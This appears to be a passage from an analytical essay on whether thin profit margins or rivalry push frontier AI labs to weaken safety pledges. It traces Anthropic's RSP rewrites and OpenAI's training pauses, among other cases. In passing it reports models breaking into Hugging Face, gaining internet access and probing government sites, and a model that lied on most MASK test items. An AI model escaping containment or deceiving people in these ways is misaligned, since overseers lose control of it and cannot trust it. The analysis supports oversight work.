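The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. First, buyers could see which products were harmful or, in some versions, find out for free or for a small fee, which AI customers often cannot do. Second, sellers had no fixed costs and could not go bankrupt, so the experiment did not test the case that worried Dewatripont and Tirole, in which a careful firm must lower its standards to survive.

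Other results suggest that high profit can weaken restraint if the profit comes from the harmful act. In the leprosy experiment by Bartling and colleagues, 41 percent of people who decided alone and only once would cancel the surgery for 10 francs or less, and 62 percent would for 20 francs or less. A lab that has promised to delay a model faces a similar temptation, which grows with the model's expected earnings. In the vaccine markets, however, prices moved in favor of whichever side had fewer traders, so those traders earned more from each harmful trade, but Sutter and colleagues found no increase in trading.

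Income is different from the reward for a particular harmful act, and a higher income may make people more careful. In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber raised buyers' incomes after the first ten rounds of a 30-round market. Buyers then chose less harmful products, but the effect was large only when the increase was about as big as China's growth in income per person between 2006 and 2017. Sellers captured some of the extra spending by raising their markups. These results fit Shleifer's argument that people spend more on ethical conduct as they get richer, but the experiment manipulated buyers' incomes rather than sellers' profits.

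Bartling and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment, by Friedrichsen, with the opposite result. Consumers could buy from a firm that charged more but paid its worker better. The 19 richer consumers favored it in 10 percent of their choices and the 18 poorer ones in 18 percent.

Stronger evidence comes from Engel's review of experiments in which one person decides how to divide money with another. When the amount doubled, people gave away almost twice as much, so the proportion they gave hardly changed. If companies behaved the same way, a lab that lost half its income would spend about half as much on safety, which might not cover safeguards with a fixed cost.

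### From small payments to large companies

Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so they can be fairly confident that a change in the rules caused a change in behavior. This is much harder to establish with real companies, which differ in many ways. The experiments show that competition does not necessarily eliminate people's willingness to give up money for others.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of how far that willingness extends. Participants in the AI race experiment could earn at most £5 in bonuses, while a month's delay could cost a leading lab more than a billion dollars in revenue. More people took the money when the payment rose from 10 to 20 francs, but we cannot infer from that how an executive would respond to a sum a hundred million times as large. The harm was also much clearer in the experiments. Participants knew that taking the money would kill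 a mouse or cancel a donation, whereas a lab that skips a test usually adds an unknown amount to an already uncertain risk, which is easier to ignore.

Companies also make decisions differently from the participants in these experiments, who mostly acted alone and anonymously. Bartling and Weber also prevented their sellers from building a reputation. An AI company's chief executive answers to a board, investors, employees and regulators, who might stop an executive from cutting corners or push a cautious one to hurry. Sharing a decision among many people may also make each of them feel less responsible, which Sutter and colleagues list among the possible reasons for bad behavior in markets.

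A single experiment is weak evidence, even about individuals. Huber and colleagues calculate that one design picked at random from their 45 could plausibly show anything from a fairly large harmful effect of competition to a moderate beneficial one. The AI race experiment used only one design, so its results could be quite different under slightly different rules.

Participants in the mouse, leprosy, vaccine, product and AI race experiments were not asked to promise restraint before being tempted to abandon it. The experiments therefore measure restraint, which is only part of what makes a pledge credible. People who have made a public promise might resist temptation for longer.

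A small change to the AI race experiment would test the effect of profit more directly. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player whose rival always stays Safe earns 59 points by staying Safe and 49 by racing. Halving every payment would leave Safe ahead, by about 30 points to 24. If each player instead paid a fixed bill of 3 points a round, and a setback canceled the bill along with the winnings, racing would earn more, by 38 points to 32. If participants responded to the bill but not to the halved payments, that would support the race models' prediction that fixed costs weaken restraint but an equal cut in everyone's profits does not.

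## How AI companies have rewritten their safety policies

A frontier lab writes its own safety framework, so it can rewrite an expensive promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made some of their safeguards depend on what rival labs do. None gave low profit as a reason, and the dates of the changes don't match the fall in prices or the companies' losses.

### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2025

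Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In a post about its later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped its original policy would force it to finish safeguards on time, because it could not launch a model without them, and would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It left the rules for the highest levels mostly blank. Even in 2023, it suspected that no company could meet them alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time those rules applied.

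Anthropic loosened some details of its safety policy before it changed the pledge itself. In 2024, according to its log of changes, it found it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much.

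A footnote in the October 2024 version also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The pause pledge therefore already had an exception sixteen months before Anthropic withdrew it.

### What version 3.0 changed

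On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which lists separately what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks every lab should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Status now |
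|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | Conditional commitment |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better | Company commitment |
| Protection from the most capable thieves | Expected at higher levels, mostly undefined | Research projects on security | Company plan; the protection itself is a recommendation to the industry |
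| Progress on security, alignment and safeguards | No public roadmap | Dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public goal |
| Assessing risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months | Company commitment |
| Outside review | Advice from experts | Published review of some Risk Reports | Commitment for the most capable models |

The difference is clearest in the rules on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any lab with such a model make a strong argument that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security close to SL4, the second-highest standard on a scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI scan the logs for suspicious behavior, test its models'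 goals systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. The company therefore promises to work on the problem, whereas its old policy made further progress depend on solving it.

The roadmap goals are weaker still. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments", though it promises to grade itself openly and to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. Its early record is good. In February 2026 it set a goal of becoming, by January 1, 2027, at least as good at finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. This was a real research problem, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence in solving it, but none of the work required Anthropic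 to hold back a product.

Unlike the old policy, the new one requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks and to acknowledge a serious risk even if other labs' models are just as dangerous. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other labs' models, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Normally, only the chief executive and one other official need to approve a report.

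Outside review matters because a lab can still write a flattering report about itself. The policy requires a review only if a model passes the AI research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company has gone further than this minimum. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the expected harm from known misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said that Anthropic might already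 have passed its threshold. This public disagreement is better evidence that the new system works than any wording in the policy.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the pause pledge. It applies to models that cross the AI research threshold, and the outcome depends on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
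|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close race in which at least one rival is careless | No |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | No, but it will make a significant effort to match it |

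These conditions resemble pacing, which can be stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so conditional promises are not necessarily empty. If OpenAI and Google made the same promise, each lab's restraint could give the others a reason to hold back.

A single careless rival cancels Anthropic's promise. Suppose each rival independently has a 70 percent chance of being demonstrably careful. The chance that all of them are careful is 49 percent with two rivals and 24 percent with four. The promise therefore becomes less likely to apply as more companies, including open-weight developers, reach the frontier, even if every lab's profit margin stays the same.

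Anthropic would also have to know how advanced its rivals' secret models are and how well those rivals guard them. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgment. The wording favors going ahead, because it requires clear or strong evidence for a delay but no particular evidence to continue.

### Four more versions and a threshold reached

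Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Readers had evidently taken version 3.0 to mean that it would not. The added wording may reassure them about Anthropic's intentions, but it is hard to see what conduct would violate it.

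Version 3.2 tightened the policy by letting the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Previously, management only had to consult the trust. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable group build a weapon far deadlier than past catastrophes. Under version 3.3, it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

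Version 3.4, dated July 8, both strengthened and weakened the policy. Anthropic now has to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But it promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, so fewer people can notice a misleading omission. The new version also narrowed the AI research threshold, which a lab passes when automation helps double the pace of AI progress. The definition now excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing down.

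The timing of the change gives reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was then very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of the August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling that would have met the threshold. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, which counts against the idea that it had changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. It based this decision on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own.

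Under the 2025 rules, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have needed safeguards stronger than ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to stop if those safeguards were not ready. The rules applied to individual models, so an expectation about future models might not have triggered them yet. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold requires the security projects, logging, tests and outside review, but not a pause. Appendix A would require a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close, but such evidence would be hard to find when OpenAI and Anthropic release competing models within hours of each other. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge less than nine months before it reached one of the thresholds the pledge covered.

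On November 30 Anthropic added a small promise that does not depend on rivals. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the promise plainly inadequate. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to extremely capable AI, so that a 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. Anthropic can still sell the model during those two weeks, so the promise delays research without reducing revenue.

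### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

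These conditions keep labs from dropping to the level of the least careful one, but they still let standards fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's stop 30 percent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 40 percent and still be more careful than the rival, and a third lab with the same clause could then do the same. How far OpenAI could go depends on its judgment about the overall risk. If criminals can already get what they want from the careless lab, stronger safeguards at OpenAI may prevent little harm.

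Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. An open-weight model with High capability could therefore meet the first condition of OpenAI's clause. In this way, cheap rivals can lead a lab to weaken its own safeguards even if they don't push down its prices or take its customers.

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its safety policy in 2026. That summer its models broke into Hugging Face, and in September a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November the company announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The earlier framework had concentrated on release and treated only the most dangerous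 models as a problem during development. Adding an earlier review makes sense after two incidents involving models that were still in testing or research.

Google DeepMind separated its own promises from advice to the industry a year before Anthropic did. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, it planned to pause work or add other protections if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every lab with comparable models uses them. It recommended these safeguards to the industry as a whole, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it doesn't require the company to announce a change or to keep its safeguards stronger than the worst lab's. In September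 2025 Google DeepMind tightened another part of the framework by extending its safety case reviews to models it uses widely inside the company.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the promise depend on rivals, because a model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe if a competitor's model would serve just as well. xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a draft policy that same month and a fuller version in August 2025. It set numerical limits for releasing a model, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A numerical limit is easier to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, but its value depends heavily on who chooses the questions.

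### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics of version 3.0 say Anthropic abandoned its most important promise when keeping it began to look expensive. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier AI research threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required a detailed argument, which Anthropic was already preparing, about the risk that a model might pursue harmful goals. It would not have triggered an automatic pause. But the models were clearly getting closer to the higher thresholds.

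Anthropic first defends the change by arguing that no company could have kept the old policy at its highest levels. It cites a RAND report which found that SL5, a security standard designed to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made the promise easy to keep by defining the higher levels weakly, but it thought this would defeat the purpose, so it chose to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

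This is a good defense against a charge of dishonesty but a weaker argument for removing the pledge. The old policy already required a pause if safeguards were not ready. If the necessary security cannot exist yet, that pause would have been long and probably costly, but this doesn't make the pledge senseless. To justify removing it, Anthropic also needs to show that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good.

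In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stops and careless ones carry on, the careless labs set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In Gan's race model, by contrast, one lab's restraint makes its rivals slow down too. But the labs in that model are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument assumes that it is more careful than its rivals. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Anthropic really is more careful, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

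The two sides also disagree about thresholds. Anthropic found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. When a strict pledge depends on such a vague threshold, a lab has a reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favor. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

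It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the pledge than that it broke it, since the company changed it publicly and before the highest thresholds applied. But the difference matters little to an outsider deciding how much to rely on the next pledge. People valued the old pledge because of what Anthropic would do later, when stopping would be expensive, and by then Anthropic had withdrawn it. The board can change the new policy too, after consulting the trust.

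Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic for rewriting its safety policy. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the rewrite. Revenue might have grown even faster without the change, but that growth makes a large loss of trust among buyers unlikely. This fits the evidence from polluting companies, which lose few sales when the people they harm are not their customers.

### Do the changes follow the money?

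If thin margins weaken safety commitments, we would expect labs to loosen their policies mostly when profits fall and tighten them mostly when profits rise. The table lists the main policy changes alongside each company's finances.

| Date | Change | Direction | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its measures depend partly on other labs | Looser | Parent company very profitable from advertising |
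| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival does without them | Looser | Operating margin of −160% for the year |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser | Serving margin of about 12% in the half-year |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge | Looser | Serving margin of about 85% in the half-year; operating loss of $1.7 billion in the quarter |
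| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains power over outside reviews | Tighter | Operating profit of $1.0 billion in the quarter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic revises its AI research threshold and who sees full reports | Mixed | Price cuts about to begin; operating loss of $0.6 billion in the quarter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI adds safety cases and earlier reviews | Tighter | Latest quarterly loss larger than revenue |
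| November 2026 | Anthropic adds a 14-day wait before using new models in research | Tighter | After steep price cuts and an operating loss, but with ample cash |

Anthropic kept its pause pledge through the first half of 2025, when its serving margin was thin. It withdrew the pledge after that margin had risen steeply, five months before the July price cuts. Judged by serving margin, this timing is the opposite of what we would expect if thin margins led companies to abandon safety commitments. The operating margin gives a less clear result. Anthropic was still losing about 36 cents per dollar of revenue in early 2026, although its revenue was growing fast and it was profitable by the next quarter.

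OpenAI was losing heavily both when it added the clause about rivals and when it later introduced stricter reviews, so something other than its losses must have prompted the tightening. The two security incidents are the most likely causes. They could also have given OpenAI a self-interested reason to tighten controls, since another break-in might have led to lawsuits or government action.

Within about two months of each other in early 2025, Google and OpenAI both made their safeguards depend on the conduct of other labs. Google had an enormous advertising business, while OpenAI depended on its investors. If a shortage of profit were the main cause, Google should have been much less inclined to make this change. Rivalry explains both changes more easily, though both labs may also have been copying an idea from a footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy.

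Pressure from investors is harder to dismiss. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on February 12, 2026, and withdrew its pause pledge twelve days later. Investors would certainly have had an interest in that pledge, but Anthropic had already raised the money and had by then been reviewing its policy for some time. It next raised a large sum when it listed on the stock market on November 19, and eleven days later it announced its 14-day wait and the delay of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Shareholders evidently did not see this much caution as a disaster, though a one-day rise could have had other causes.

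Eight changes at three companies are enough to show that margins alone don't determine safety policy, since a rich lab may weaken its policy and a lab with heavy losses may strengthen one. But they are too few to rule out or measure a modest effect. Suppose thin margins raised the chance that a lab would loosen its policy in a given year from 30 to 50 percent. Over two years, three labs would make an average of 1.8 such changes in total with healthy margins and 3 with thin ones, a difference that chance could easily hide. The eight changes also provide less evidence than eight independent decisions would, because the labs watch and copy one another.

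The companies' stated reasons support the same conclusion as the dates. Anthropic attributed version 3.0 to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company would struggle to meet. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both argued that safeguards achieve less if other labs don't use them. None of the three cited prices or margins as a reason. Anthropic mentioned its own costs once in its post, saying that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs" and warning that higher levels might be different. TIME reported that Kaplan denied giving in to market incentives.

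Companies have a motive to blame rivals and governments rather than their own need for revenue, so their explanations deserve only limited weight. Anthropic has been fairly open about commercial pressure in general. In the policy, it concedes that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he maintains that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

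The prospectus is more revealing, because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors about its risks. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If he is right, a long pause would threaten Anthropic's future profits no matter how healthy its current margin is.

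## What companies did when a pledge cost money

Frontier labs have sometimes accepted real costs for safety. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it would not drop two limits on military use. OpenAI twice stopped important training in 2026, while it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. But none of these steps seems to have seriously threatened a lab's place at the frontier. Rich companies have also not kept their promises noticeably better than those that lose money.

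A costly step is stronger evidence of credibility when the company promised it in advance. A lab that acts only after an accident may be protecting itself from another one, and some cautious decisions also make commercial sense.

| Date | What the company did | Its finances at the time | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI reportedly gave its alignment team much less computing power than it had promised | Losses, with large outside investors | Broken pledge |
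| August 2025–February 2026 | xAI, OpenAI and Google released models that critics say did not meet their own frameworks | Google very profitable, the others dependent on investors | Disputed pledges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic kept two limits on military use | Operating loss of $1.7 billion in the quarter | Kept pledge |
| April 2026 | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies | Operating profit of $1.0 billion in the quarter | Caution beyond its pledges, perhaps with commercial benefits |
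| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Quarterly loss larger than revenue | Reaction to an incident, and partly a kept pledge |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI paused training again | Quarterly loss larger than revenue | Reaction to an incident |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic rich in cash, OpenAI losing heavily | New pledge with a low cost |

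### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

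The promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered a fixed amount of computing. Suppose OpenAI used ten times as much over the four years as it had secured by July 2023. The team's share would then have been only 2 percent of the total. (The 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's 2026 monitoring is a share of something else, and does not make good this promise.)

Microsoft had recently agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, so a lack of cash doesn't convincingly explain why the safety team didn't get the computing it was promised. But chips were scarce, and any that went to the team could not serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model. OpenAI was both losing money and racing its rivals, so we can't tell from this case whether the losses or the competition mattered more. The promise was also worded in a way that made it easy to neglect, because it set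 no yearly amounts and OpenAI could always provide the computing later.

### Releases that tested the frameworks

Most conflicts between safety and revenue are much smaller than this and arise when a finished model is ready for release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases recorded by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

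In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it works as an agent, as coding models often do.

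In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet that standard, but said the wording was ambiguous. In its view, the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside critics Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

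The same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. It first said that its tests of the older model covered the update, then that it had done more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

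Each company had an explanation, and Gallagher does not show that any of these releases caused harm. But the three companies behaved alike despite having very different finances. Google could easily have afforded to publish new tests or wait another week. If thin margins were the main reason for cutting corners, Google should have behaved differently from the other two.

A more likely cause is that each company interpreted its own rule while it had a product waiting for release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The pressure came from the prospect of slowing down while competitors kept building, and a profitable lab would face it too.

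### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a lab keeping a limit at a known cost. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

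Anthropic refused to give way. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can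 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract was worth about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. The wider risk was harder to judge in advance. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, so most customers evidently stayed. The case doesn't fit the economic theory of reputation, in which buyers leave a company that breaks its word, because a very large buyer punished Anthropic for keeping its word.

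Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in the same month, with the same margins, cash and investors, so the two decisions make an unusually good comparison. Both limits were expensive, but it kept the military limits and dropped the pause pledge. The military limits lost it some customers but left it free to build better models as fast as before, while a long pause would have let its rivals get ahead. That difference fits the rivalry explanation much better than the profit explanation.

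Rivalry may not be the only explanation. It is easier to tell whether a contract permits autonomous weapons than whether a model has crossed a vague danger threshold, and employees may have cared more about the military limits. Those limits were also fairly narrow. Axios quotes Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, on how far companies have moved from their earlier broad prohibitions on military work. He named Anthropic among those now trying to work with the military.

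### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find thousands of unfixed security holes in all the leading operating systems and web browsers. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, the company judged the model too dangerous to release publicly and offered it to about forty companies instead. Delaying a public release gives software makers time to fix such holes before criminals can use the same tool.

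This decision seems to have gone beyond Anthropic's formal pledges, since its policy at the time did not clearly require it to withhold a model because of its hacking ability. The lost sales were probably substantial but temporary, as Anthropic began selling a different top model, Fable 5, to the public in June.

A limited release also has commercial advantages. A lab with little spare computing capacity may not be able to serve a very large model to everyone, and warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. Some commentators thought Anthropic wanted to raise its valuation before its stock market listing. The blog post mentions this theory but does not endorse it, because motive can't be inferred from timing alone. The Next Web reports that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. A lab loses fewer customers by limiting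 a release when its closest competitor does the same.

Withholding Mythos worked only partly, because an unauthorized group reached the model on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to a supplier's systems. A lab can therefore bear most of the cost of a delay and still lose some of the benefit to a security failure that would have cost less to prevent.

In an earlier case, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI had no commercial product then, so the delay cost it little revenue. Anthropic had far more to lose in April 2026, and again in November, when it postponed its next model. It was also much richer by then, which is consistent with the idea that money makes caution easier. But techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic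 kept its pause pledge while investors valued the company at $4 billion and later at $183 billion, and dropped it when they valued the company at $380 billion. As a company grows, it can more easily afford caution, but it also loses more money by pausing.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI first paused training because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and because it decided on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on August 18.

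Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first. It also adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A short pause costs little, and the time limit leaves less room for argument than a promise to stop when risks become "unacceptable".

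The August pause was partly a kept pledge, because OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. It was also a reaction to an embarrassing break-in, and even without a pledge, OpenAI had good reason to secure systems that its own models had just escaped from. The evidence about Astra makes the pause a better test of the framework than it would have been after the break-in alone, but the two came so close together that we can't tell what OpenAI would have done if it had only had the evidence about Astra.

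The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes it as the second in three months. It was more clearly a reaction than the first, since it followed another failure to contain a model. OpenAI later stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's (2026) *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

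OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how much money the pauses cost. Its revenue and adjusted loss imply it spent about $21 billion in the third quarter, or $230 million a day. If the pauses wasted a tenth of that spending for 25 days, they cost about $570 million, or 5 percent of the quarter's loss. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the estimate leaves out any sales OpenAI will lose because later models are delayed.

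OpenAI held back alone both times. A few days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on. OpenAI stopped for about two weeks despite heavy losses and close rivals, which is evidence that a lab in that position can restrain itself.

It is much weaker evidence about a long pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol two days into the second pause, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, so customers kept getting new models while it fixed its research systems. A six-month pause would have left it with nothing new to sell, just when a lab with large losses would most need money from investors.

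### The call to slow down together

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the industry "pace the frontier" by improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its commitments and examine how it trained its models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

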